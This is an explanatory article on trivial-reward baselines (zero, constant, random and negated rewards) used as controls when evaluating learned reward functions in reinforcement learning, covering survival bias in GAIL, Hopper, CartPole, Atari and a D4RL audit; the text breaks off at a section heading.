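# Trivial-reward baselines for evaluating learned reward functions in reinforcement learning

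## Reward functions, learned rewards and the zero-reward comparison

A trivial-reward baseline is a control experiment in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high numerical score. Researchers often fit the scoring rule to human judgments, then check the rule by training a program on it and measuring how well the program does the task. The baseline repeats the training with a score that contains no information about the task, such as zero at every step. If the program trained on zeros does about as well, the first program's performance is not evidence that the fitted rule is good.

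### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it acts on. At each step the environment is in some state, such as the joint positions of a simulated robot or the picture on a game screen, and the agent picks an action, such as pushing a joint or pressing a button. The environment then moves to a new state. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each step, and training changes the policy to maximize the total of those numbers.

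*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a household robot whose policy is a list of the rooms it cleans. If cleaning the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 2 and the kitchen 3, a robot that cleans the attic and the kitchen earns 4.

In longer tasks a reward usually counts for less the later it arrives. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks it a little more with every step, and the return is the discounted sum:

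$$G = \sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, three steps with a reward of 1 each give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. The policy or the environment can be random, so the agent's objective is the expected return $J(\pi)$, the average return over all the runs policy $\pi$ could produce. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

### Learning a reward from people

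Unlike video games, most practical tasks do not come with a score, and writing one by hand is hard. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even fitting a peg into a hole from camera images requires a complicated reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of scrambling an egg in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A simple formula for this task will often produce behaviour that maximises the formula but is not what its designer wanted. With a learned reward, nobody has to write the formula, because an algorithm fits the reward function to human data.

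One kind of data is demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrated behaviour. In the version that Gleave and Toyer derive, the reward is at first a weighted sum of measurable features of each step (for a car, perhaps speed and distance from the kerb). The algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights and compares that policy's average features with those in the demonstrations. It raises the weight of any feature that the policy shows too little of, lowers the weight of any that it shows too much of, and repeats until the averages match. If the demonstrator's true reward is also a weighted sum of these features, the policy then earns as much of it as the demonstrator did. Many weightings can produce such a match, so the method chooses the one whose policy is the most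 random.

The other common kind of data is comparisons, and fitting a reward to them is preference-based reward learning. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a neural network $\hat r$ that gives a reward to each step, using the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise choices into scores:

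$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1})}{\exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 1}) + \exp \sum \hat r(\text{clip 2})}$$

Each sum runs over the steps of one clip. If clip 1 totals 3 and clip 2 totals 2, the model predicts that people will prefer clip 1 about 73% of the time; equal totals give 50%. Fitting adjusts the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made (formally, it minimises the cross-entropy between predictions and choices). The predictions depend only on the difference between the totals, so adding the same constant to every step changes no prediction for clips of equal length. The comparisons therefore don't determine the overall level of the reward, and Christiano and colleagues shifted it to an average of zero.

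### The usual test of a learned reward

The standard evaluation runs as follows.

1. Take a benchmark task that has its own reward function, the true reward, and hide that function from the reward learner.
2. Collect demonstrations or comparisons and fit a learned reward to them. An artificial judge that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward often stands in for people.
3. Train a policy on the learned reward. In offline reinforcement learning, where the agent trains on a fixed set of recorded behaviour and never acts during training, this means attaching a learned reward to every recorded step and running the training algorithm on the relabelled recordings.
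4. Run the finished policy and add up the true reward that it earns.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method, where a rollout is one run of a policy. The method is meant to test only the learned reward, but its result also depends on the training algorithm, the data and the environment.

A reward that matches people's wishes can still get a poor score because the training algorithm fails to optimise it, which Gleave and colleagues count as a false negative. Implementation details alone can cause this. Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) used *DERAIL*, a set of small diagnostic tasks, to compare two implementations of the same method for learning a reward from demonstrations. On a task that involved tracing a parabola, one came close to the expert's return and the other did worse than random actions.

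The data can also inflate the score. Many offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded actions, so if experts produced the recordings, the agent will look expert under almost any reward. The environment can have a similar effect. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) observed in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, a plan for a Minecraft contest, that in many Atari games an agent that misses the winning moves gets stuck or dies, so the game itself reveals much of what a good player does. Gleave and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the next state is random whatever the agent does. All policies then earn the same expected return, so a worthless reward scores as well as the true one.

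*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of rewards that estimate a robot's progress on its task, warns that better policy performance does not by itself show that a reward is faithful.

### Three runs instead of one

Researchers can separate these causes with two controls, as laboratory scientists do, each of which requires one more training run. The negative control keeps the algorithm, its settings, the data and the environment the same but replaces the learned reward with a trivial one. The resulting score is what the agent gets without any information about the task. The positive control uses the true reward instead, and its score shows what this algorithm can achieve when the reward is right.

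The headroom is the gap between the two controls, calculated as the score of the agent trained on the true reward minus the score of the agent trained on the best trivial reward. The recovered share is the fraction of that gap that an agent gains by training on the learned reward, or (learned − trivial) / (true − trivial).

Suppose a simulated cart must navigate to a charging dock, and its score is the percentage of trials that end there. Five invented outcomes show how the readings differ.

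| Trivial | Learned | True | Headroom | Recovered share | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 90 | 80 | 87.5% | The learned reward supplies most of what a reward can add here |
| 78 | 80 | 90 | 12 | 16.7% | Algorithm, data and environment account for nearly all of the 80 |
| 10 | 12 | 90 | 80 | 2.5% | The task needs a reward, and training on this one fails |
| 10 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 50% | Training fails even on the true reward, so there is no verdict on the learned one |
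| 40 | 20 | 90 | 50 | −40% | The learned reward steers the agent away from the dock |

A learned-reward score of 80 appears in two cases with nearly opposite meanings, and a researcher who ran only the usual test could not tell them apart. The recovered share of 50% can also mislead, because the headroom is so small that a difference of two points becomes a large fraction of it. Judging how large a margin must be to be convincing would require real data on the spread between runs.

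If an agent scores 12 when trained on the learned reward and 90 when trained on the true reward, the learned reward may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to optimise, since an algorithm that succeeds with one good reward may fail with another. Training on a learned reward can also produce higher scores than training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on a reward learned from 1,400 artificial comparisons, and these agents did slightly better on simulated robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier to behaviour that usually led to success.

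A high recovered share also applies only to the environment in which the test took place. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and gets the highest possible score. If A later becomes unreachable, an agent following the same reward goes to C, the worst of the three, and no trivial-reward run would reveal this problem.

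Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, advised training offline algorithms on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to isolate what maximising the return contributes. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran trivial rewards on existing benchmarks before choosing where to test their own method. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for robots, used measured task completion as a positive control. On its drawer task, every run trained on this reward raised the success rate, by 12 to 19 percentage points. The training procedure could therefore learn the task, so the optimiser could not explain a learned reward's failure there.

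### Why zero reward makes every policy optimal

The negative control works because every policy is optimal when the reward is always zero. If every $r_t$ is zero, the return of every run is zero, so every policy has an expected return of zero, whether the agent paces in circles or drives straight to the dock.

This fact first appeared as a nuisance. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, in their paper of 2000 on inverse reinforcement learning, gave an exact condition for a reward function to make the expert's behaviour optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it for a reward $R$ that depends only on the state:

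$$(P_{\text{expert}}(i) - P_a(i))\,(I - \gamma P_{\text{expert}})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ and action } a$$

Here $P_{\text{expert}}(i)$ and $P_a(i)$ are the probabilities of reaching each next state from state $i$ under the expert's action and under an alternative action $a$. The term $(I - \gamma P_{\text{expert}})^{-1} R$ gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. If $R = 0$, both sides are zero, so the condition holds for any expert, competent or not. Komanduru and Honorio call this solution degenerate because it makes all other policies optimal too.

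To avoid trivial solutions such as the zero reward, Ng and Russell preferred, among the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal, one under which the expert's action beats the next-best action by a wide margin, and they penalized large rewards. Komanduru and Honorio require a margin of at least 1, which a zero reward cannot meet. Comparison data also offer some protection when fitting a reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a zero reward gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, so any regularity in people's choices moves the fit away from zero. However, a policy trained on the fitted reward may still do no better than one trained on a zero reward.

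This degeneracy is useful in an evaluation because a zero reward cannot favour one policy over another, so whatever the agent ends up doing comes from the algorithm, the data or the environment. The resulting behaviour varies a good deal. An algorithm that adds its own bonus for varied actions will push the agent toward randomness. With Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method for training language models that compares several answers to the same question, a zero reward produces no push. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gives an example in which rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 become adjustments of +1, −1, +1, −1, while equal rewards all become zero.

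### Trivial, misleading and single-cue rewards

Skalse and colleagues define a reward function as trivial on a set of policies if all of them have the same expected return. A reward of zero is trivial in every environment. A constant reward $c$ at every step is trivial if episodes never end, because every policy then earns $c/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 for a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99. If episodes can end early, the return from a constant reward depends on how long the episode lasts. Training with zero reward therefore tests what happens without a reward signal, while training with a constant also captures any effect of the reward's sign and level.

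Shin and colleagues used a constant reward equal to the average true reward over the whole dataset. This keeps the average reward level the same and removes only the differences between good and bad steps. Zero and the average can lead to different scores, so the headroom uses whichever scores best.

A random reward varies but carries no information about the task. It tests whether a fluctuating signal of the right size is enough to produce a learned reward's gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, a fair coin flip decides whether each answer of a language model is rewarded, so right and wrong answers have the same chance. Li and colleagues labelled each recorded step with a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and an agent can learn to pursue such numbers once they are fixed in the data. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used random rewards to test a method for software-engineering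 agents that already trained on an automatic pass-or-fail check. Adding a reward based on rankings of the agent's attempts raised average accuracy from 31.0% to 33.2%. Adding random rewards in the same range of sizes gave 30.9%, so the improvement came from the rankings and not from the mere presence of an extra signal.

The negated true reward often appears in the same tables, but it is misleading rather than merely uninformative. It contains the same information as the true reward with the sign reversed, and the policy that maximises it is the worst possible one for the task. *Probe with Participation Trophies* makes the same distinction between a coin flip and a reward for wrong answers, which still depends on knowing which answers are correct. A negated reward is a harsher test than a zero reward. If an agent trained on it still does well, the algorithm and the data are overriding the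 reward. The negated reward should not be used to calculate the headroom.

A single-cue reward also carries a little information. It depends on one easily measured quantity, such as elapsed time or the length of an answer, rather than on the task itself. Tasks tend to be further along when more time has passed, so a reward based on elapsed time can train a respectable policy. Comparing a learned reward with a single-cue reward tests whether the learned one has captured anything beyond the cue.

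### Random policies and behaviour cloning

Two other baselines are easy to confuse with a trivial reward. One is a random policy, which picks its actions by chance and has had no training. Freire and colleagues put a random policy at 0 and an optimal one at 1 on their scale of returns. That scale is sensible for comparing whole systems, but a learned reward's score on it includes everything the training algorithm and the data achieved. The cart in the earlier example scored 78 when trained on a trivial reward, 80 on the learned reward and 90 on the true one. If random driving scores 5, the learned reward covers 88% of the distance from the random policy to the true-reward score, but only about 17% of the distance from the trivial reward.

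Behaviour cloning trains an agent to copy the recorded actions by supervised learning, without using a reward. Some offline algorithms reduce to behaviour cloning when the reward is zero. Shin and colleagues show this for advantage-weighted regression, which also imitates recorded actions but gives each one the weight $\exp((R - V)/\beta)$, where $R$ is the return that followed the action, $V$ is the return normally expected from that state and $\beta$ is a constant. With zero reward, $R$ and $V$ are both zero, so every weight is 1 and the algorithm copies all the actions equally. Other offline algorithms behave differently. On a task with a simulated hopping robot, Li and colleagues found that agents trained on zero, random or negated rewards often did significantly better than behaviour cloning on the same recordings. An agent trained on a learned reward may therefore beat behaviour cloning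 and still do no better than one trained on zero reward.

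## Hopper, CartPole and Atari: tasks where staying alive is enough to score

An agent trained on a constant reward can still learn to balance a pole, even though the reward contains no information about the task. This happens in tasks where an episode (one attempt at the task) can end early, for instance when the pole falls over. If better policies produce longer episodes, a reward of 1 per step adds up to more for a better policy, and the agent learns the task from the rule that ends the episode.

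### How a constant reward favours long or short episodes

Suppose that every step has the same reward $c$ and that the episode lasts $T$ steps. The return is

$$G = c + \gamma c + \gamma^2 c + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} c$$

Multiplying both sides by $\gamma$ moves every term along by one place. Subtracting the result from the original sum cancels everything except the two ends:

$$G - \gamma G = c - \gamma^T c \quad\Rightarrow\quad G = c\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{1-\gamma}$$

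Since $\gamma$ is less than 1, $\gamma^T$ shrinks and the fraction grows as the episode gets longer. The agent therefore maximizes its return by making the episode last as long as possible if $c$ is positive, and by ending it quickly if $c$ is negative. If all episodes have the same length, every policy earns the same return regardless of $c$.

CartPole is a standard beginner's task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The rules are on the *Cart Pole* page of the documentation for Gymnasium, a widely used library of environments. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart leaves the visible track, or after 500 steps. The true reward is 1 for every step. The table uses $\gamma = 0.99$ to compare a policy that drops the pole after 20 steps with one that balances it for all 500.

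| Reward per step | Return if the pole falls after 20 steps | Return if it stays up for 500 | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 18.2 | 99.3 | Balancing |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| −1 | −18.2 | −99.3 | Dropping the pole |
| +1, every episode fixed at 500 steps | 99.3 | 99.3 | Neither |

CartPole's true reward is a constant. Any other positive constant, such as 0.3 or 7, has the same optimal policies, so the headroom over the best trivial reward is zero. If the only negative control were a zero reward, which gives the agent no reason to balance the pole, a learned reward that was merely positive everywhere would appear to have captured the whole task. On tasks that can end early, the controls should therefore include a positive and a negative constant as well as zero.

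The documentation of imitation, a software library of algorithms for learning from human data, describes CartPole as solvable by learning a single bit, the sign of the reward. The same is true of MountainCar, where a car must climb a hill and the episode ends at the top, but there the sign should be negative. Comparisons between clips of equal length cannot determine the sign, because adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change which clip scores higher. That constant does not affect which behavior is best when episodes have a fixed length, but on CartPole it can determine whether the agent learns to balance the pole or drop it.

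### An untrained discriminator on Hopper

The best-known demonstration of this effect involves generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a policy alongside a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability $D$ that a given step came from an expert's demonstrations rather than from the agent. A common reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which is higher for steps that look more like the expert's. As training continues, the discriminator learns to detect the remaining differences and the agent learns to remove them.

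In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran GAIL with an untrained discriminator that output 0.5 at every step, so the reward was always $-\log(0.5) = \log 2$, or about 0.69. Without seeing any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000 on Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot should hop forward as fast as it can. That was about a third of the expert's score and more than behaviour cloning achieved.

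Hopper's scoring explains most of this. According to Gymnasium's *Hopper*, the true reward at each step is 1 for being upright, plus the forward speed, minus a small penalty for large forces. The episode ends if the torso drops too low or leans more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), and otherwise lasts 1,000 steps. A robot that stays upright in place for a whole episode collects about 1,000 points. The agent's score is close to that, which suggests it had learned to stay up and little else. However, Kostrikov and colleagues report only the score, and a robot that hopped for a while and then fell could reach the same total.

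The comparison with behaviour cloning is less impressive than it looks, because Kostrikov and colleagues followed Ho and Ermon in keeping only every twentieth step of each demonstration to make imitation harder. They note that behaviour cloning is competitive with GAIL when the demonstrations are complete.

The result still changes how to interpret a Hopper score. Suppose an expert earns 3,000, a random policy earns roughly nothing, and an agent trained on a learned reward earns 2,000. On the usual scale from random to expert, the learned reward scores 67%. But if an agent trained on a constant reward earns 1,000, and we use the expert's score in place of the score of an agent trained on the true reward, the recovered share is only 50%. If the agent trained on the learned reward also earned only 1,000, the learned reward would score 33% on the usual scale, but its recovered share would be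 zero.

Shah and colleagues cite the Hopper result as one reason for their Minecraft contest. They say the discriminator was initialised to a constant, which could suggest that it was then trained as normal. In the original experiment, the discriminator stayed fixed throughout, so the reward never changed.

### Why the end of an episode counts as zero

When an episode ends, the training algorithm counts no further rewards. This is mathematically the same as sending the agent to an absorbing state, which it can never leave and where every step is worth zero. The zero comes from how most implementations handle the end of an episode, not from fitting to human data. It matters because the agent is trained to choose between this zero and the learned rewards available elsewhere.

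If the learned reward is always positive, every ordinary state is better than the absorbing state, which gives zero reward, so the agent avoids ending the episode. This is called survival bias. If the learned reward is always negative, the absorbing state is better, and the agent tries to end the episode as soon as possible, which is called termination bias. For a constant reward $c$, both biases would disappear if the absorbing state also gave $c$ per step. The steps after the end would then add $\gamma^T c/(1-\gamma)$ to the return, making the total $c/(1-\gamma)$ for every episode length.

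GAIL's reward $-\log(1-D)$ is never negative, so survival bias remains even when the discriminator is well trained. Kostrikov and colleagues show this with a task that has three states: a start, a middle and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from start to middle to goal. An agent could instead go from the middle back to the start once, then follow the expert's route to the goal.

For an agent that takes this detour, the best possible discriminator outputs 1/2 for the step from start to middle, because that step makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the agent's. It outputs 2/3 for the step to the goal, which is half of the expert's steps but only a quarter of the agent's. The step back never appears in the demonstrations and gets a reward of zero. In natural logarithms the other two rewards are 0.69 and 1.10. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the expert's route earns

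$$0.69 + 0.99 \times 1.10 \approx 1.78$$

while the detour earns

$$0.69 + 0 + 0.99^2 \times 0.69 + 0.99^3 \times 1.10 \approx 2.44$$

The agent does better by wandering than by copying the expert, even though the discriminator has correctly identified the wasted step.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) extend the argument to demonstrations of any length in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They imagine a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ for each action the expert would take and zero for any other. An agent can follow the expert until just before the final step, then alternate between wrong and right actions forever. It loses a reward of $R$ now but receives $R$ at every second step afterwards, for a discounted total of $\gamma R/(1-\gamma^2)$. This total exceeds $R$ whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about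 0.618, and at a typical value of 0.99 it is about $50R$.

### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* is to learn the value of ending an episode instead of leaving it at zero. Kostrikov and colleagues add an absorbing state to the end of every recording, both the expert's and the agent's. An extra input is set to 1 in that state, and all the other inputs are 0. The discriminator then trains on absorbing steps along with ordinary ones, so it can learn whether the expert tends to end episodes or to prolong them. Counted from the last real step, the return becomes

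$$r_{\text{last}} + \gamma r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^2 r_{\text{abs}} + \gamma^3 r_{\text{abs}} + \dots$$

where $r_{\text{last}}$ is the reward for that step and $r_{\text{abs}}$ is the learned reward for each step in the absorbing state. The terms after the first add up to $\gamma r_{\text{abs}}/(1-\gamma)$, but training was much less stable when the algorithm used this total directly.

In one test, a simulated robot arm had to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. People recorded 600 demonstrations using a virtual-reality headset. An agent trained with the always-positive reward and no treatment of absorbing states failed completely. Discriminator-Actor-Critic learned the tasks quickly.

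This remedy has a weakness when an episode can end in several ways. The absorbing state looks the same after a success as after a failure, so if much of the return comes from being there, the agent has little reason to care how it arrived. Jena and colleagues tested this on five small grid worlds:

- In Empty, the agent walks to a goal square.
- In DoorKey, it must first find a key and unlock a door.
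- In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts.
- In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door and then the blue one, and opening the blue one always ends the episode.
- In DistShift, both the goal and a strip of lava end the episode.

Jena and colleagues also ran constant rewards of +0.69 and −0.69, the values GAIL's two usual formulas give when $D$ stays at one half. The table shows the share of trials in which the agent completed the task, from three training runs with 20 trials each. The negative learned reward is $\log D$. The reward that can take either sign is $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which they propose as the better choice.

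| Task | Constant +0.69 | Constant −0.69 | Learned, always negative | Discriminator-Actor-Critic | Learned, either sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | 0.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.97 |

Here, unlike in Hopper, the useful constant reward is negative. An agent trained only to end the episode solves Empty every time, so the learned rewards' perfect scores there are not evidence that they captured the task. On DistShift, the same baseline succeeds in 65% of trials. Of the remaining gap to 100%, the always-negative learned reward closes 57%, and the one that can take either sign closes 91%. RedBlueDoors is the most informative of the five tasks because agents trained on either constant reward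 never solve it.

Discriminator-Actor-Critic did worse on GoToDoor than a negative constant, which fits the argument about endings that look alike. But this result comes from only three runs, and the spread was wide. The paper's text gives the constant's success rate on GoToDoor as 0.25 instead of 0.38, which is consistent with an agent that goes to the nearest of four doors. Jena and colleagues also used their own version of the algorithm, which learns only from the current policy's behaviour, while the original reuses older experience.

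### Two tests that differ only in the sign of the reward

Published implementations of the same algorithm can differ in this bias. Freire and colleagues built two of their diagnostic tasks, EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−, to detect it. Both tasks have the same three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until the episode reaches its limit of 10 steps, or move to the third and end the episode early. Each step earns +1 in EarlyTerm+, where the best policy is to stay as long as possible, and −1 in EarlyTerm−, where the best policy is to leave at the first chance.

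Three implementations of GAIL were trained on demonstrations from an optimal expert, with 15 random seeds each. The versions from the imitation and Stable Baselines software libraries matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random actions on EarlyTerm−. The version in Justin Fu's research code had the opposite results. Each implementation failed one of the two tests, even though the demonstrations always showed the right behaviour, because the sign built into its reward had more influence than the demonstrations.

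Comparing implementations on Hopper alone would favour those with a positive bias, and comparing them on MountainCar alone would favour Fu's. Neither ranking would be strong evidence of which version learns better from demonstrations. Running both tests takes little compute because the tasks are small, and passing both rules out a fixed preference for long or short episodes.

Preference-based reward learning failed in a different way, with some seeds reaching expert level and others doing no better than random. The implementation that Freire and colleagues tested compares clips of equal length, which all tie because every step has the same true reward. The reward network therefore learned nothing from the comparisons and kept its initial values. Whether the agent continued the episode or ended it depended on chance, as one would expect if the data do not determine the sign of the reward.

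### Atari agents that never saw the score

Survival is also enough to score well in some Atari games, though few of them have a bonus for standing still. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that a reward of +1 for each step alive and 0 on death produces a high score in Breakout. The player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, so keeping the ball in play longer means hitting more bricks.

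Their main experiment removed this cue. They trained agents on 48 Atari games without the score and without any signal that an episode had ended. The only reward was curiosity, which they measured as the error of a network that predicts what will happen next:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t, a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is what the agent sees, $a_t$ is its action, $\phi$ is a network that condenses the screen into a short list of numbers, and $f$ predicts that list for the next screen. The agent gets more reward where $f$ predicts poorly. In one version, $\phi$ learned to pick out the parts of the screen that the agent's actions affect. In another, its weights were random and fixed.

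Agents with the learned $\phi$ scored higher than a random policy in 75% of the games, and agents with the random $\phi$ did so in 70%. An appendix gives about 71% and 67% for most of the training period. A random policy is a weak baseline, but in some games curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In others, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, they sometimes did worse than the random policy.

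Shah and colleagues attribute the result to Atari games ending when agents make the wrong moves. However, these agents received no end-of-episode signal. Death still mattered because it sent them back to the opening screens, which they had seen most often and could predict best, so little there was new. Burda and colleagues also suggest that game designers lead players onward by showing them new things, which would make novelty a good guide to progress. Even with the end of an episode hidden, the game therefore still leaks some information about the task.

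A curiosity bonus is closer to a single-cue reward, with surprise as the cue, than to a strictly trivial reward. Some policies earn far more of it than others, and it changes during training as familiar places become predictable. In Pong, a curiosity-driven agent's episodes kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was prolonging rallies instead of winning points. When Burda and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent switch it to random channels, the agent learned to reach the goal much more slowly.

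The Atari result shows that an agent can score many points in these games without any data about what people want, so beating a random policy on Atari is weak evidence that a learned reward is good. But the result cannot be used as the trivial score when calculating headroom. The relevant controls would be agents trained on zero and constant rewards, with the same end-of-episode signal used for the learned reward.

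### Making every episode the same length

The most common remedy is to stop episodes from ending early. Christiano and colleagues did this in 2017, before the Hopper result appeared, because they had found that the rules for ending an episode reveal information about the task even when the reward is hidden. In their simulated robot tasks, an episode continued after the robot fell over, but the robot incurred a penalty. In the Atari games, they hid lost lives and game endings from the agent, so it experienced one continuous episode even though the game still restarted. When an artificial judge supplied the comparisons, they added a penalty for endings in every game except Pong. The agent had to learn all these penalties from comparisons, like the rest of the reward.

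The seals project offers versions of standard benchmarks with such leaks removed, including episode boundaries and on-screen scores. It can hide the end of an episode either by moving the agent into an artificial absorbing state, where actions have no effect and the observation stays the same until time runs out, or by restarting the task without signalling the restart to the agent. The learned reward also applies to steps in the absorbing state, so a constant reward no longer favours survival.

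A silent restart is a weaker protection, given how the curious Atari agents behaved. The score is also hard to hide completely. The seals project's overview, *Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications*, warns that most of its Atari games still show the score. The project's change log, HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases*, records a later update that masks the score in seven games.

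GAIL still works when episodes continue after a fall. In *imitation*, Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) tested it on a version of Hopper with this change. Averaged over five runs, GAIL scored 2,671, the expert 2,631, behaviour cloning 2,243 and a random policy −60. Standing upright for 1,000 steps would earn only about 1,000, so GAIL had learned to hop. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a related method, also matched the expert on Hopper but scored only 722 on a two-legged walker, where the expert scored 2,673. The benchmark didn't test a constant reward, so the exact share of the expert's score it would recover is unknown, but it would give the agent no reason to stay upright.

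Fixed-length episodes have drawbacks. They slow training by including steps in which nothing the agent does matters any more. For example, a robot that falls at step 50 of a 1,000-step episode may spend the other 950 steps on the floor. The reward learner also needs data about those steps, because it now has to learn that falling is bad. Finally, scores on the altered task are not directly comparable with published scores on the original.

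The imitation library's developers accept these drawbacks. By default, the library stops with an error if a user tries to train GAIL, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning or preference comparisons on episodes of variable length. Behaviour cloning is exempt because it copies individual actions and cannot exploit episode length. The developers also argue in the documentation that learning a reward for the absorbing state does not remove the leak and only lets all algorithms exploit it equally. If researchers disclose the leak, the developers allow an exception for tasks where the ending reveals little compared with what the agent has to learn, such as a robot solving a Rubik's cube without falling over.

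Early termination is still the default elsewhere. In Gymnasium 1.2.0, released in June 2025, Hopper ends the episode when the robot falls unless the user turns that rule off. A researcher who wants to keep the standard task can instead measure how well agents score from the termination rule alone, by training one agent on a constant positive reward and another on a constant negative one. This requires two more sets of training runs. Recorded datasets can also have a length bias, which fixing the length of new episodes does not remove.

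### Open-ended tasks with human judges

For their BASALT contest, Shah and colleagues instead chose Minecraft, because its players pursue many different goals and so surviving or seeing new places would reveal little about any particular one. The contest has four tasks: find a cave, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, build a pen in a village and put two animals in it, and build a house that matches its neighbours. Contestants get a description in English and recordings of people doing the tasks, but no reward function. Human judges watch videos of two agents and decide which did better, and a rating system turns these decisions into scores.

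An agent that Shah and colleagues trained by behaviour cloning partly succeeded at the waterfall task. It learned to walk up to existing waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but rarely made one. Pouring the water takes up a tiny fraction of the recorded actions, so an agent can copy most of what people do and still leave out the main step. A human judge can see this at once, but a score based on time survived or distance covered would not reflect it.

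Human judging is expensive and less exact. The organisers estimated that it would cost about $100 per submission. They planned to pay for it only once, at the end of the contest, and to have contestants compare one another's agents until then. Different judges may judge the same videos differently, so nobody can reproduce the scores exactly, and the ratings can vary a lot without many comparisons.

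A positive control is also impossible in tasks without a reward function. No one can train an agent on the true reward for building a house that fits in with a village, so the headroom and the recovered share cannot be computed. A negative control is still possible, because judges could compare an agent trained on a learned reward with one trained on zero or a constant. The contest proposal does not include such an agent, and it bases its claim that Minecraft reveals less than Atari on the design of the tasks.

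## D4RL: the audit by Shin, Dragan and Brown

If the recordings show competent behaviour, an agent that learns offline can do well on a worthless reward by copying them. This effect does not depend on episode length. To find out how often it happens, Shin and colleagues took 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, replaced every reward with zero or with a constant, and trained agents on the altered data. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021), a workshop paper, reported a first version of this audit. The 2023 journal version compares the same scores with a different formula.

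### What the datasets contain

Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, paired simulated tasks with recordings, typically a million steps long. The audit uses five groups of tasks:

- In Maze2D, a ball must reach a fixed goal. In the recordings, a planner steers it to one randomly chosen location after another.
- In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot should run forward as fast as possible.
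- Hopper is the one-legged robot from the previous section.
- In Flow, the agent controls some of the vehicles on a ring road or at a motorway merge and should keep traffic moving. The recordings in the audit come from vehicles that accelerated at random.
- In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm must bring a microwave, a kettle and other items into a desired arrangement. People provided the demonstrations.

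HalfCheetah and Hopper each have five datasets, named after the skill of the policy that produced them. "Random" comes from an untrained policy and "medium" from one whose training stopped early. "Medium-replay" contains all the data collected while training the medium policy, "medium-expert" is half medium and half expert data, and "expert" contains only expert behaviour.

Fu and colleagues also introduced a common scale on which a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. According to *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), these correspond to raw scores of −280 and 12,135 for HalfCheetah, and −20 and 3,234 for Hopper. The benchmark is still in use. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) tests a new algorithm on D4RL and reports its results on the same scale.

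### Changing only the rewards

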